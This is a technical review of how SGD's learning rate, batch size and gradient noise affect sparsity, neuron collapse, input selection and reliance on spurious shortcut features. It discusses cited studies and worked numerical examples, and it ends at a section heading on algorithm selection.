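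The most direct attempt to answer this question concerns grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. Han and colleagues (2025) used a penalty to keep networks from becoming flatter and found that this hindered the change from memorising to generalising. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the low-loss volume shrank steadily during grokking. The two studies used different measures, and Han and colleagues' measure covers only the last layer.

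Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a flaw in that penalty. Adding the same numbers to the last-layer weights of every class leaves all predicted probabilities unchanged but can make the penalty arbitrarily large. In 45 paired tests, the penalty gave different updates to networks that computed the same function, and their predictions differed after one step. With a corrected version, which first subtracts the average weights across classes, their predictions still matched. In longer runs on CIFAR-10, interventions of this kind substantially reduced performance on new data, and the effect was reversible. The evidence that they specifically delay generalisation after memorisation was less consistent.

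## Why can noise and large steps leave a sparser or simpler network?

In some small models where researchers can calculate which solution training reaches, gradient noise often favours sparse solutions, which use only a few of the inputs. Image classifiers trained with large learning rates also tend to end up with fewer active or distinct neurons. But large steps without noise can make a solution less sparse, and in one recent study changing η and B hardly affected the solution.

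### Diagonal linear networks

A diagonal linear network predicts a weighted sum of its inputs, Σβᵢxᵢ, where each coefficient βᵢ is the product uᵢvᵢ of two weights. It can represent the same functions as ordinary linear regression, but training it can lead to a different solution.

Suppose every uᵢ starts at √2α and every vᵢ at 0, so that all coefficients start at zero. With very small steps and no noise, each coefficient ends at

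βᵢ = α² sinh(2sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to βᵢ, added up over the training time. The function sinh is nearly a straight line for small values and grows exponentially for large ones. If α is large, small values of sᵢ are enough to fit the data, and the coefficients are proportional to them, as in ordinary linear regression. If α is small, the sᵢ have to be large, and the coefficient with the largest sᵢ outgrows the others.

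The earlier model with output 2a + b and target 1 shows the difference. Ordinary gradient descent ended at a = 0.4, b = 0.2. If a and b are each products of two weights, the result depends on α:

| Initial scale α | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.401 | 0.197 |
| 0.1 | 0.476 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.498 | 0.005 |

As α shrinks, training approaches a = 0.5, b = 0, which has the smallest sum of absolute coefficients of any solution. Minimising that sum is a standard statistical method for finding sparse solutions. But Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021) point out in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* that tiny initial weights also slow training, because the gradient vanishes when all the weights are zero.

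### Noise acts like smaller initial weights

In the two-weight model, every step with a nonzero error shrinks the gap between the squared weights. The same happens here for each coefficient:

new (uᵢ² − vᵢ²) = (1 − η²gᵢ²) × old (uᵢ² − vᵢ²),

where gᵢ is the derivative of the batch's loss with respect to βᵢ. The gap starts at 2α², so shrinking it has nearly the same effect as starting from a smaller α. Gradient noise makes gᵢ² larger on average, and the gap shrinks further.

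Pesme and colleagues proved this for a stochastic differential equation that approximates SGD. With high probability, the noisy run ends where a noiseless run would have ended from the smaller initial scale

α exp(−2ηm∫L dt),

where m is the mean square of the input in question and the integral adds up the loss over the training time. With m = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a loss integral of 5, an initial scale of 0.1 acts like one of 0.037. The slower the loss falls, the larger the integral and the stronger the push towards sparsity, so slower progress can mean better selection.

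In a test with 40 examples, 100 inputs and five nonzero coefficients, SGD had a lower validation loss than full-batch gradient descent at every initial scale shown. The theorem requires a small learning rate, and its noise model treats the errors on all examples as equally large.

### Large steps with and without noise

*(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula for the solution training reaches, which holds for any step size provided training converges. For normally distributed inputs, and learning rates low enough for the paper's convergence proof, the total shrinkage of the gaps is proportional to η/B. This matches the temperature account, but the solution also depends on how the shrinkage is spread over the coefficients.

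When the initial weights are very small, training approximately minimises Σ ln(1/αᵢ)|βᵢ|, where αᵢ is the effective initial scale for coefficient i. If the shrinkage lowers one coefficient's scale from 0.1 to 0.01, the penalty on that coefficient doubles. Shrinking all the scales equally favours sparse solutions, but shrinking those of the useful coefficients more than the rest discourages sparsity.

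Full-batch gradient descent has this second problem because the useful coefficients have the largest gradients. In a simple case, the training set has 20 examples with independent, normally distributed inputs of variance 1, and the correct solution has three coefficients equal to 1 and the rest zero. At the start of training, the expected squared full-batch gradient is 1.2 for a useful coefficient and 0.15 for a useless one, a ratio of 8. With a batch of one, the values are 5 and 3, a ratio of about 1.7. Sampling noise therefore makes the shrinkage larger and much more even across coefficients.

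Even and colleagues tested this with 20 examples, 30 inputs and three nonzero coefficients. Higher learning rates lowered the test loss for SGD but increased it for full-batch gradient descent. Both effects were strongest just below the rate at which training diverged. Near that limit, the weights bounce and the loss falls slowly, so the shrinkage builds up over a long time. In full-batch training, the useful coefficients bounce the most and gradually move towards zero. The explanation is partly empirical because it relies on the observation that the first few updates largely determine how the shrinkage is spread.

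The formula of Even and colleagues also contains a second term, which they treated as negligible. Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *Mind the Drift*, show that it matters when steps are large. They call its effect Drift, though it is unrelated to the drift along a valley that label noise causes. Write z for η times the gradient with respect to one coefficient. Each update then contributes −ln|1 − z²| to the shrinkage and

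ln|(1 + z)/(1 − z)| − 2z

to the Drift. The shrinkage doesn't depend on the sign of z, but the Drift does. While a coefficient keeps moving in one direction, the Drift makes further movement in that direction cheaper. In the limit of small initial weights, it offsets 7% of the added cost when |z| = 0.1, 34% when |z| = 0.5 and 69% when |z| = 0.9. Once training oscillates, z changes sign at every update and the contributions to the Drift nearly cancel, while the shrinkage continues.

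Large steps therefore need not prevent full-batch gradient descent from finding a sparse solution. But in one example with three inputs, where the data allow a sparse solution with coefficients (0, 0, 3.1) and a denser one with (2.19, 2.19, 0), full-batch training ended closer to the sparse solution at a learning rate of 0.3 than at 0.4. Stability helps explain the difference, because the sparse solution has a sharpness of at least 6.2, which is below the 2/η limit of 6.7 at the lower rate but above the limit of 5 at the higher one. A run at 0.4 can settle only where the third coefficient is about 1.05 or less.

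Sanyal and colleagues also found that noise does not guarantee sparsity. On a problem with 48 examples, 768 inputs and four nonzero coefficients, they trained with a learning rate of 0.35 for 500 epochs and then 0.05. Neither full-batch gradient descent nor SGD with batches of 12 recovered the sparse solution. A modified update that moves the shrinkage to coefficients with small gradients came much closer to it.

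### Sparser features during a plateau

Deep networks have no such formula, so the evidence comes from measuring what they learn. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2023) studied a common schedule that keeps the learning rate high for a long time and then lowers it. At the high rate, the training loss soon levels off, but the longer training stays on this plateau, the better the network does on new data after the rate is lowered.

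In their explanation, the weights bounce between the sides of a valley, which keeps the loss from falling. SGD is equivalent to full-batch gradient descent with random errors added to the labels, and the variance of those errors is proportional to the training loss. So while the loss stays on a plateau, the noise acts like label noise of constant strength and gradually moves the weights towards simpler solutions.

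In a diagonal linear network, theory predicts that the useless coefficients shrink exponentially towards zero during the plateau. The useful ones fluctuate around their correct values by an amount proportional to √(ηδ), where η is the learning rate and δ is the level of the loss. These fluctuations keep the loss high and hide the improvement. Lowering the learning rate removes them and leaves the sparse solution.

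For deep networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues propose that the noise shrinks the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights wherever they are not needed to fit the data. To track this, they measured the rank of the matrix of these derivatives in small networks. The rank is the number of independent ways that changing the weights can change the outputs. In all the networks with ReLU neurons, they also measured the average percentage of neurons in a layer that are active and distinct, counting neurons with a correlation of at least 0.95 as one. A lower percentage means sparser features.

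Both measures fell during the plateau. In DenseNets, a type of deep convolutional network, typically 50% to 60% of the neurons near the output were active and distinct after training with small learning rates, compared with 10% to 20% with larger ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, test error was about 60% with a small learning rate and about 35% with a large one. These runs used no weight decay, momentum or data augmentation.

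This contrast may arise partly because networks trained at small learning rates barely learned any features. Their early and middle layers stayed close to their random initial weights, as in lazy training. A comparison between runs of a small three-layer network is cleaner, because all runs ended at the same training loss of 0.001. Runs with longer plateaus still had lower test loss and sparser features.

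Even larger steps can leave a network too simple to fit all its data, as happened in a regression with 12 data points. Andriushchenko and colleagues leave open whether sparser features cause the better accuracy on images. Their DenseNet experiments used one batch size, so they do not show whether η/B controls the effect.

### Neurons that collapse

Noise can also trap training at a simpler network. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that SGD cannot leave certain sets of weights once it enters them. If two neurons in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, every batch gives them identical gradients, so they stay identical. If all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are zero, and its activation function maps zero to zero, its gradients are zero on every batch and it stays inactive. A hidden layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 sets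 of the first kind, one for each pair of neurons, and 100 of the second, one for each neuron.

As the weights approach a set where two neurons are identical or one is inactive, the noise that would separate the two or revive the inactive one shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance. This draws the weights towards the set. Suppose each update multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average weight across runs stays the same, but one update of each kind leaves a weight at 75% of its original size, so in a typical run it shrinks towards zero.

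For a single weight w, the set w = 0 attracts the stochastic differential equation for SGD if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0,

where L″(0) is the curvature of the loss at zero and D(w) is η/(2B) times the variance of the single-example gradients at w. If the noise is strong enough, the condition can hold even when L″(0) is negative, so training can end at a local maximum of the loss.

The two-weight model gives a concrete case. Let its target be a small positive number y, with fresh label noise of variance σ² at every use. At u = v = 0 the loss is not at a minimum, because it falls as u and v grow together. But the condition for attraction becomes

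y < ησ²/(2B).

With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a noise level of σ = 1, training with a batch size of one drives the product uv to zero for any target below 0.05. A batch size of ten lowers this threshold to 0.005. For a target of 0.1, a batch size of one leaves uv averaging only 0.05 until the learning rate falls.

Collapse therefore removes weak patterns whether or not they are real. Chen and colleagues studied a linear network trained on another network's outputs with noise added. Strong patterns in such data come mostly from the other network and weak ones mostly from the noise, so collapse improved performance on new data. Collapse would also remove a real pattern below the threshold, and the network would then fit the data worse.

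This gives a second explanation for why a long plateau helps. With y = 0.02, σ = 1 and a batch size of one, the weights typically shrink by a factor of about 3 million during a plateau of 5,000 updates at η = 0.1. Lowering η to 0.01 cuts the threshold to 0.005, so the weights can grow again, but recovery takes about 100,000 updates. Doubling the length of the plateau doubles that delay. Weak patterns may therefore not return before training ends, although strong ones are ready almost at once.

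Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in deep networks by training VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Several layers contained large groups of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights, and higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. They also kept the learning rate at 0.1 after the loss and accuracy had levelled off, then lowered it to 0.01 at different times. Lowering it later left fewer independent neurons and gave higher final accuracy.

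These networks were also trained with weight decay, which by itself pulls unused neurons towards zero, and does so faster at a higher learning rate. Changing the batch size had complex effects on the number of independent neurons, although the theory predicts a simple dependence on η/B. The evidence that collapse happens at large learning rates is therefore stronger than the evidence that temperature causes it.

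### Learning which inputs matter

A network can block an irrelevant input in its first layer or cancel its effect in later layers. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect of SGD*, found that the batch size affects which happens. They trained networks from the same initial weights to compute the sine of the sum of only some of the inputs. Full-batch gradient descent and SGD reached similar losses, but only SGD with small batches brought the first-layer weights on the irrelevant inputs close to zero.

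In the two-weight model, an irrelevant input has a first-layer weight u and a second-layer weight v whose product should be zero, which requires only one of them to be zero. Starting from u = 1 and v = 0.5, gradient descent with very small steps preserves u² − v² = 0.75, so it stops at u = 0.87 and v = 0. If errors persist, SGD keeps shrinking u² − v², faster with smaller batches, and u also goes to zero.

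Beneventano and colleagues proved a related result for deep linear networks trained with squared error. On average, one SGD update multiplies a first-layer weight on an irrelevant input by

1 − ηam − η²a²c²/(2B),

where m is the mean square of the input, a measures how strongly the later layers pass on the neuron's output, and c depends on the fourth moment of the irrelevant inputs. Full-batch gradient descent has only the first two terms. Per unit of training time, the extra shrinkage from SGD is proportional to η/B.

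If *a* reaches zero first, the shrinkage stops and the first-layer weight keeps its value. In a two-layer diagonal network with ten irrelevant inputs, the chance that full-batch gradient descent removes all ten in the first layer is below 1 in 1,024.

SGD's advantage depends on errors that persist, for example because the labels are noisy or the model cannot fit them exactly. The irrelevant input must also vary, because if a pixel is blank in every training image, its weights receive no gradient and only weight decay can remove them. The result does not cover spurious features, which predict the training labels.

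When the later layers cancel an irrelevant input completely, the network computes the same function as if the first layer had removed it. The batch size then changes the weights and the internal organisation but not the output. A network that removes the input in its first layer could still be easier to interpret, because that layer would show which inputs the network uses.

### Nine settings, one solution

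Noise strength does not always affect which solution training reaches. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, trained linear networks to copy their input, with noise added to the target outputs. Their networks were residual, meaning that each layer adds its result to its input. With two layers, the output is

(I + W₂)(I + W₁)x,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. Setting both weight matrices to zero solves the task, but so does any pair of layers in which the second undoes the first.

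SGD generally did not choose the zero-weight solution. If the label noise has a different variance λ in each output, theory predicts that the first layer stretches some directions and compresses others, and the second layer reverses this. The prediction comes from adding to the loss a penalty on large minibatch gradients, much like the one that Smith, Dherin and colleagues derived. For a direction that the first layer multiplies by a and the second by 1/a, this penalty is proportional to

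(η/B)(a² + λ/a²).

Its minimum is at a = λ^¼, which is 1.41 for a noise variance of 4 and 0.71 for a variance of 0.25. The ratio η/B multiplies the whole expression, so it does not change where the minimum is.

Arditi and colleagues tested this with three learning rates from 0.0025 to 0.01 and three batch sizes from 8 to 32, which gave a 16-fold range of η/B. They ran each of the nine combinations ten times and averaged the first layer's stretching over the last quarter of training. The average error relative to the prediction was 0.5% to 4.8%, compared with 58.5% for the zero-weight solution. Smaller learning rates and larger batches reduced the fluctuations around the predicted solution but did not shift the solution itself.

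The label noise here never fades, so the weights can finish drifting in every run. In a regression that the network can fit perfectly, the noise disappears as the loss falls, and the final solution depends on how far the weights have drifted before the noise is gone.

The noise strength also matters when something opposes the noise, such as weight decay. Weight decay favours a = 1, so the learned value is a compromise between the two effects. For a network with 16 inputs, a weight-decay coefficient of 0.01 and a noise variance of 4, their equation gives a = 1.34 at η/B = 0.001 and a = 1.15 at η/B = 0.0001. In their tests with weight decay, the learned values closely matched the equation.

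The theory does not prove that SGD converges to these solutions. In tests with two inputs, the theory was less accurate when the main directions of variation in the inputs were at 45° to those of the label noise than when they were parallel or perpendicular. The experiments used fresh data at every update, so they provide little evidence about networks that can memorise a fixed training set.

How the network represents its weights can matter more than the noise strength. When Arditi and colleagues wrote each weight matrix as a product of two matrices, SGD did reach the zero-weight solution, even without weight decay. The layers' contributions fell to 0.2% of the input's size, compared with 91% when SGD trained the matrices directly. In networks with ReLU activations, the figures were 0.3% and 87%. The noise vanishes at the zero-weight solution, as it does for Chen and colleagues' inactive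 neurons.

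## Do these settings change how far a network relies on shortcuts?

A shortcut is a feature, such as the background of a photograph, that predicts the label in the training data but not when the network is used. In several sets of experiments, networks trained with larger learning rates or smaller batches relied less on shortcuts, sometimes by a wide margin. Only some of the proposed explanations depend on η/B. Networks still seem to learn the shortcut first under all of these settings, but the settings affect whether they later learn something better.

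### Cows, camels and worst-group accuracy

Suppose a network is trained to tell cows from camels, and in the training photographs 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. The animal's shape is a core feature, because it indicates the label in any setting. The background is a spurious feature. A cow on grass is a bias-aligned example, and a cow on sand is a bias-conflicting example, because its background suggests the wrong label.

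Ordinary test photographs usually come from the same source as the training set, so they have the same mix of animals and backgrounds. A network that uses only the background scores 95% on them, and so does a network that uses only shape and misclassifies 5% of animals regardless of background. On cows on sand, however, the background network scores 0% and the shape network scores 95%. Researchers therefore group the test images by label and spurious feature and report the worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy of any group. Alternatively, they use an unbiased test set, in which the spurious feature is unrelated to the label and the background network would score 50%.

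Training accuracy can also hide a network's reliance on a shortcut, because a large network can memorise the training examples that the shortcut gets wrong. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), classifiers often reached perfect accuracy on these bias-conflicting training examples but did consistently badly on new ones.

Networks use shortcuts even when the core feature determines every label. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* (2023) studies a linear model and traces this to a preference for large margins. When the shortcut and the core feature agree, using both gives a more confident output than using the core feature alone, which lowers the loss on most examples.

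### The order in which a network learns

In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) gave an early account of how the learning rate could matter. They wanted to explain why a network trained at a low learning rate is often ahead of one trained at a high rate at first, but falls behind once the high rate is lowered.

The artificial data contain two patterns. In the noisy pattern, a flat boundary separates the two classes, but finding its exact position takes many examples. The compact pattern consists of three almost identical directions, with one label for the middle direction and the other label for the two on either side. No flat boundary can separate the two labels, but a neural network can memorise the pattern from few examples. In the training set, 20% of examples contain only the noisy pattern, 20% only the compact one, and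 60% both.

At a low learning rate, the network quickly memorises the compact pattern. It then has little left to learn from the 80% of examples that contain this pattern, so it learns the noisy pattern from the remaining 20%. At a high learning rate, random fluctuations prevent the fine adjustments that the compact pattern requires. The network learns the noisy pattern from 80% of the examples first and the compact one after annealing, so it does better than the low-rate network on new examples that contain only the noisy pattern. Unfinished training cannot explain the difference, because in the theorem the low-rate run continues until its training loss is equal to or lower than that of the high-rate run.

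The proof adds Gaussian noise with a fixed variance to each gradient instead of sampling batches. The size of the resulting fluctuations follows the earlier formula for one weight near a minimum, with weight decay in place of the curvature. If the noise came from small batches, the fluctuations would therefore depend on η/B. Li and colleagues also proved that a low learning rate gives the same benefit if noise is added inside the network and reduced later, so in this theory the benefit comes from the noise rather than the step length.

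One experiment added a small, memorisable patch to CIFAR-10 images. A network trained with a low initial learning rate memorised the patch immediately, while one that started with a high rate did not memorise it until the rate was lowered. The low-rate network did worse on unmodified images because it had relied on the patch early in training.

A high learning rate delays whichever pattern needs more precise weights, which isn't always the shortcut. Here it was the patch, but an animal's shape is usually harder to learn than the colour of the background, so a high learning rate could instead delay the shape, which is the core feature.

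### Higher learning rates and less shortcut use

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of the learning rate in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. Four of their datasets combine or alter familiar images so that each dataset has a known shortcut. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy on unbiased test data among the learning rates they tried, for two sizes of image classifier. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate.

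| Core feature | Spurious feature | Bias-conflicting training examples | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a digit | Its colour | 2.5% | 68.3–91.5% | 55.7–86.4% |
| Left digit | Brighter right digit | 2.5% | 85.4–95.6% | 42.0–95.7% |
| Object in a photograph | Digit beside it | 10% | 26.2–47.5% | 23.3–34.4% |
| Object in a photograph | Type of image corruption | 10% | 35.2–47.8% | 36.3–45.5% |

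The effect was much smaller in fully connected networks, where accuracy on the coloured digits ranged only from 72.7% to 76.1%. In a fully synthetic task, the label was whether a list of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones, and a shorter list provided the shortcut. Accuracy on this task ranged from 55.3%, close to guessing, to 85.7%. Barsbey and colleagues also used CelebA, a set of portrait photographs in which hair colour and gender are correlated. The worst-group accuracy of a pretrained transformer on CelebA ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%.

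They also measured how strongly individual neurons respond to a single class on unbiased data, where only the core feature identifies the class. For ResNet-18 on the coloured digits, the average ranged from 0.38 to 0.63 and was higher at higher learning rates. Prunability, the average share of accuracy that survives when 10% to 90% of the neurons are removed, ranged from 0.25 to 0.77. These results fit the evidence that large steps lead to sparser networks. However, sparser activity is probably not the reason for the better accuracy, because accuracy improved even at learning rates too low to make activity sparser.

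Most of these networks trained at a constant learning rate until they classified every training example correctly, so the low-rate runs had not stopped too soon. Networks with equal training accuracy can still have different losses, but when Barsbey and colleagues continued training on the coloured digits until the loss was below 0.00001, test accuracy barely changed. They found similar effects with Adam and with a learning rate that fell tenfold after 1,000 updates.

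Other settings worked nearly as well as the learning rate. With ResNet-18 on the coloured digits, changing only the learning rate gave a best accuracy of 92.2%, compared with 91.2% for momentum, 90.3% for batch size and 89.7% for a penalty on squared weights. With two digits, the best batch size slightly beat the best learning rate, 96.6% to 96.4%. The learning rate had a clearer advantage over batch size in prunability on the coloured digits, at 0.80 against 0.66, but a penalty on absolute weights reached 0.86. Combining a high learning rate with the penalty on squared weights gave the highest accuracy on the coloured digits, 94.3%.

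The batch-size result is the most informative for the temperature account because shrinking the batch adds noise without lengthening the steps. Noise therefore seems to contribute to the effect. The study did not change η and B together at a fixed ratio, so it can't show whether the ratio is what matters.

Barsbey and colleagues suggest that avoiding hidden shortcuts also explains why large learning rates help on ordinary image tasks. On CIFAR-10, they estimated how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. Networks trained with low learning rates relied more on backgrounds and textures, while those trained with high rates relied more on the outlines of objects. Their example images are a biased sample, since they chose ones that most high-rate networks classified correctly and most low-rate networks did not. Two numerical measures, including the share of the contribution that came from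 the background, showed the same difference between the networks.

### Confident mistakes

Barsbey and colleagues propose that the network first learns the shortcut, so it classifies bias-aligned examples correctly and bias-conflicting ones incorrectly. In their account, a large learning rate then makes the weights and outputs grow quickly, so both the correct and incorrect predictions become more confident.

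Cross-entropy assigns a high loss to confident mistakes. In a task with two classes, let m be the output's distance from the decision boundary. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)) for a correct prediction and ln(1 + e^m) for an incorrect one. At m = 1, the losses are 0.31 and 1.31. If 2.5% of the examples are bias-conflicting, meaning that the shortcut predicts the wrong class for them, they account for about 10% of the total loss. At m = 5, the losses are 0.007 and 5.01, and they account for 95%. Training then behaves as if these examples were far more common, and large updates disrupt the neurons that rely on the shortcut.

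At a low learning rate, the network can instead memorise the exceptions one by one and keep the shortcut for everything else.

In these experiments, the peak share of a batch's loss that came from bias-conflicting examples during training strongly predicted accuracy on unbiased data. The learning rate changes both, so this correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. Focal loss provides a more direct test because it gives extra weight to hard examples. With it, ResNet-18 reached 91.8% accuracy on the coloured digits, almost as high as with the best learning rate. On photographs with a digit beside them, it reached only 40.4%, compared with 47.5% with the best learning rate. Extra weight on bias-conflicting examples may therefore explain most of the learning rate's effect on the coloured digits but less of it on the photographs.

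### A penalty that opposes the shortcut

Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (*Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, 2026) attribute the gain to gradient noise. They argue that the gain comes from SGD's built-in penalty on large minibatch gradients. Smith, Dherin and colleagues derived this penalty, which grows with η/B when batches are small.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) offers an intuition using a dataset whose only snowy pictures show huskies, so a network comes to associate snow with dogs. A batch without a snowy husky does not reinforce this association, and a large enough step can move the weights away from it. This intuition is incomplete because batches with snowy huskies reinforce the association more strongly than the full dataset would. The two effects cancel except for the small correction that produces the penalty.

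A linear model shows how the penalty works. The details of the proof and experiments here follow an online summary, Papernotes' *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*. Each input has a core feature y, which equals the label (1 or −1), and a spurious feature kz. The sign z matches the label except in a fraction ρ of examples, and k > 1 makes the spurious feature larger than the core one. Let a be the weight on the core feature and s be k times the weight on the spurious one. With an exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy on correct predictions, the average loss is

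(1 − ρ)e^(−a−s) + ρe^(−a+s).

For any given a, the loss is lowest at s = ½ ln((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 1.47 when ρ = 5%. Using the shortcut to some extent therefore lowers the loss, although the core feature alone could bring it as close to zero as desired. While a is below 1.47, this solution misclassifies every bias-conflicting example.

The fraction of bias-conflicting examples varies from batch to batch, with variance ρ(1 − ρ)/B. The gradients vary with it, which adds to SGD's built-in penalty the term

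(η/B) ρ(1 − ρ) e^(−2a) (sinh² s + k² cosh² s).

This is smallest at s = 0, where the classifier ignores the shortcut, and it also falls as a grows. With ρ = 5% and k = 2, it is 6.3 times as large at s = 1.47 as at s = 0. Using the shortcut increases it because aligned and conflicting examples then have gradients that point in very different directions, so a batch's gradient depends heavily on how many of each the batch contains.

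In full-batch gradient descent, only a penalty on the full gradient remains. For a given a, that penalty is lowest at s = 1.47, so it does not favor abandoning the shortcut. Mirzaie and colleagues prove that, when ρ is below ⅓ and both k and the training set are large enough, full-batch gradient descent increases the weight on the shortcut in proportion to η. In SGD, noise adds an opposing shift proportional to kη/B, which outweighs the increase when the batch is small enough.

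In this model, raising the learning rate η reduces shortcut use with small batches but increases it with the full batch. Shortcut use also depends on more than the ratio η/B, because doubling both η and the batch size B leaves the helpful shift unchanged but doubles the harmful one.

The confident-mistake mechanism does not require noise, since large full-batch steps can also make the outputs grow quickly. Training with large steps on the full training set would therefore be a good way to tell the two explanations apart. Barsbey and colleagues mostly used batches of 16 or 100, so their main results cannot be used to distinguish them. The theorems of Mirzaie and colleagues assume a small learning rate, so they do not cover catapults or the edge of stability, where large steps have their strongest effects.

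### Worst-group accuracy at different batch sizes

Mirzaie and colleagues also trained deep networks on data with 5% bias-conflicting examples. For each batch size, they tried six learning rates and reported the one with the highest worst-group accuracy:

| Batch size | Coloured digits | Photographs joined to digits | Birds on land or water | Portraits (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67.5% | 59.3% | 79.7% | 46.0% |
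| 16 | 68.4% | 56.3% | 77.7% | 51.9% |
| 64 | 67.5% | 51.9% | 67.9% | 40.5% |
| 256 | 64.7% | 43.4% | 68.2% | 45.0% |

Small batches did best on all four datasets, though the results for portraits are too irregular to show a clear trend. If only η/B mattered, a higher learning rate could make up for a larger batch, and each column would be roughly constant as long as the six rates covered a wide enough range. The drop in accuracy at larger batches suggests either that the range was too narrow, perhaps because training became unstable at high rates, or that batch size has a separate effect, as the linear model predicts.

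When BERT was trained with a fixed learning rate, average accuracy was a poor guide to its use of shortcuts. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, raising the batch size from 8 to 128 lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.7% to 53.7%, while average accuracy stayed at about 92%. Too little training is an unlikely explanation, because it would probably have lowered both. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, raising the batch size from 8 to 256 lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.6 points and average accuracy by 2.8, which looks more like a general loss of performance than a greater use of shortcuts.

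Batches of 8 give 32 times as many updates per epoch as batches of 256. According to Papernotes, the study does not systematically measure the extra training time that small batches need. A comparison at a fixed number of updates, like the one by Smith, Elsen and De, would show more clearly how much of the gain comes from noise.

### A task where the shortcut wins

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a result that seems to point the other way. Their inputs are lists of d entries, each 1 or −1. The label follows the XOR (exclusive or) rule: it is 1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match. The third entry equals the label except in a fraction ρ of examples.

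Neither of the first two entries predicts the label on its own, so a neuron has to combine them, while the third entry predicts it directly. At the start of training, the gradient on the shortcut weight is therefore about √d times larger than the gradients on the weights for the first two entries. Both features then grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a large head start. Once the network classifies the aligned examples confidently, their gradients shrink, which removes most of the pressure to learn the XOR rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones, even after enough training to learn XOR from data without the shortcut.

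The theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network trained by online SGD, which uses new examples for every update. It requires a small learning rate, batches of many more than d examples, and a ρ that shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log d. Such large batches leave very little gradient noise, so the theorem does not show whether more noise would make the network rely less on the shortcut.

If ρ stays constant, the shortcut weight stops growing when a few confident mistakes balance many confident correct predictions. The core feature can then catch up. In an idealised version with one neuron, the core weight grows from a small value w₀ and overtakes the shortcut weight after a training time of about

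ln(√γ/w₀) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)γ), where γ = ln((1 − ρ)/ρ).

For w₀ = 0.001, the training time, again the number of updates times η, is 18 when ρ = 10% and 84 when ρ = 1%. At η = 0.05, that is about 370 and 1,700 updates. In this idealised case, a higher learning rate makes the change happen sooner but does not affect whether it happens.

In simulations with 100 entries and batches of 5,000, several neurons learned the XOR rule after about 500 updates when ρ was large enough. Other neurons kept the shortcut, so the network never completely lost it.

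The theorem is compatible with the experiments on learning rate and batch size because it mainly concerns an earlier stage of training. The mechanism of Barsbey and colleagues starts after the network has learned the shortcut. Dziugaite, Mirzasoleiman and colleagues (2023) also proved that, early in training, a network's outputs can separate examples with spurious features.

Shortcut reliance also depends on whether training reuses data. A network that always sees new examples cannot memorise the exceptions, so they keep causing large losses until it learns the core feature. With a fixed training set, it can memorise them and keep using the shortcut, because almost no loss remains to change it. Learning rate and batch size may matter most with a fixed set, where they can affect whether the network memorises the exceptions or learns the core feature first. Consistent with this, *Beyond Implicit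 Bias* reports that small batches gave no implicit-bias advantage in image and language experiments with fresh data.

### How researchers choose the final network

Worst-group accuracy also depends on when training stops and which run researchers keep. *Distributionally robust neural networks for group shifts* (2020) studied training that concentrates on the group with the highest loss. Adding early stopping or an unusually strong penalty on large weights raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks. Differences in stopping time could therefore matter as much as differences in learning rate.

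Choosing the learning rate by ordinary validation accuracy can favour shortcuts. Mirzaie and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy kept rising with the learning rate after average accuracy had almost peaked, until training became unstable. A researcher who looks only at the average therefore has little reason to pick the higher rate. In the *Reproducibility study*, tuning by ordinary validation accuracy produced networks that relied heavily on shortcuts.

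Mirzaie and colleagues avoided this in their comparison of image classifiers by choosing runs by worst-group accuracy, which requires knowing the shortcut in advance. Their figures are the best results for each batch size, rather than what someone unaware of the shortcut would get. Barsbey and colleagues reported results across the whole range of usable learning rates, so their main finding does not depend on picking one run.

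The choice of optimiser also affects how far a network relies on shortcuts. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that Adam gave significantly better worst-group accuracy than SGD, and slightly better average accuracy, across four standard benchmarks, including Waterbirds and CelebA. It proposes that this is because Adam learns a richer set of features, whereas SGD tends to learn only the simplest ones.

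## Can they decide which algorithm a network implements?

The learning rate can decide which algorithm a network learns in at least one case. In a study of modular addition, a task simple enough for researchers to read the learned algorithm from the weights, networks memorised at a higher learning rate but learned a general method at lower ones. A higher temperature therefore does not always favour general solutions. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, predicts which of several solutions a learner should prefer. However, it is unclear how closely SGD follows the theory, and the theory's temperature is not η/B.

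### The Clock and the Pizza

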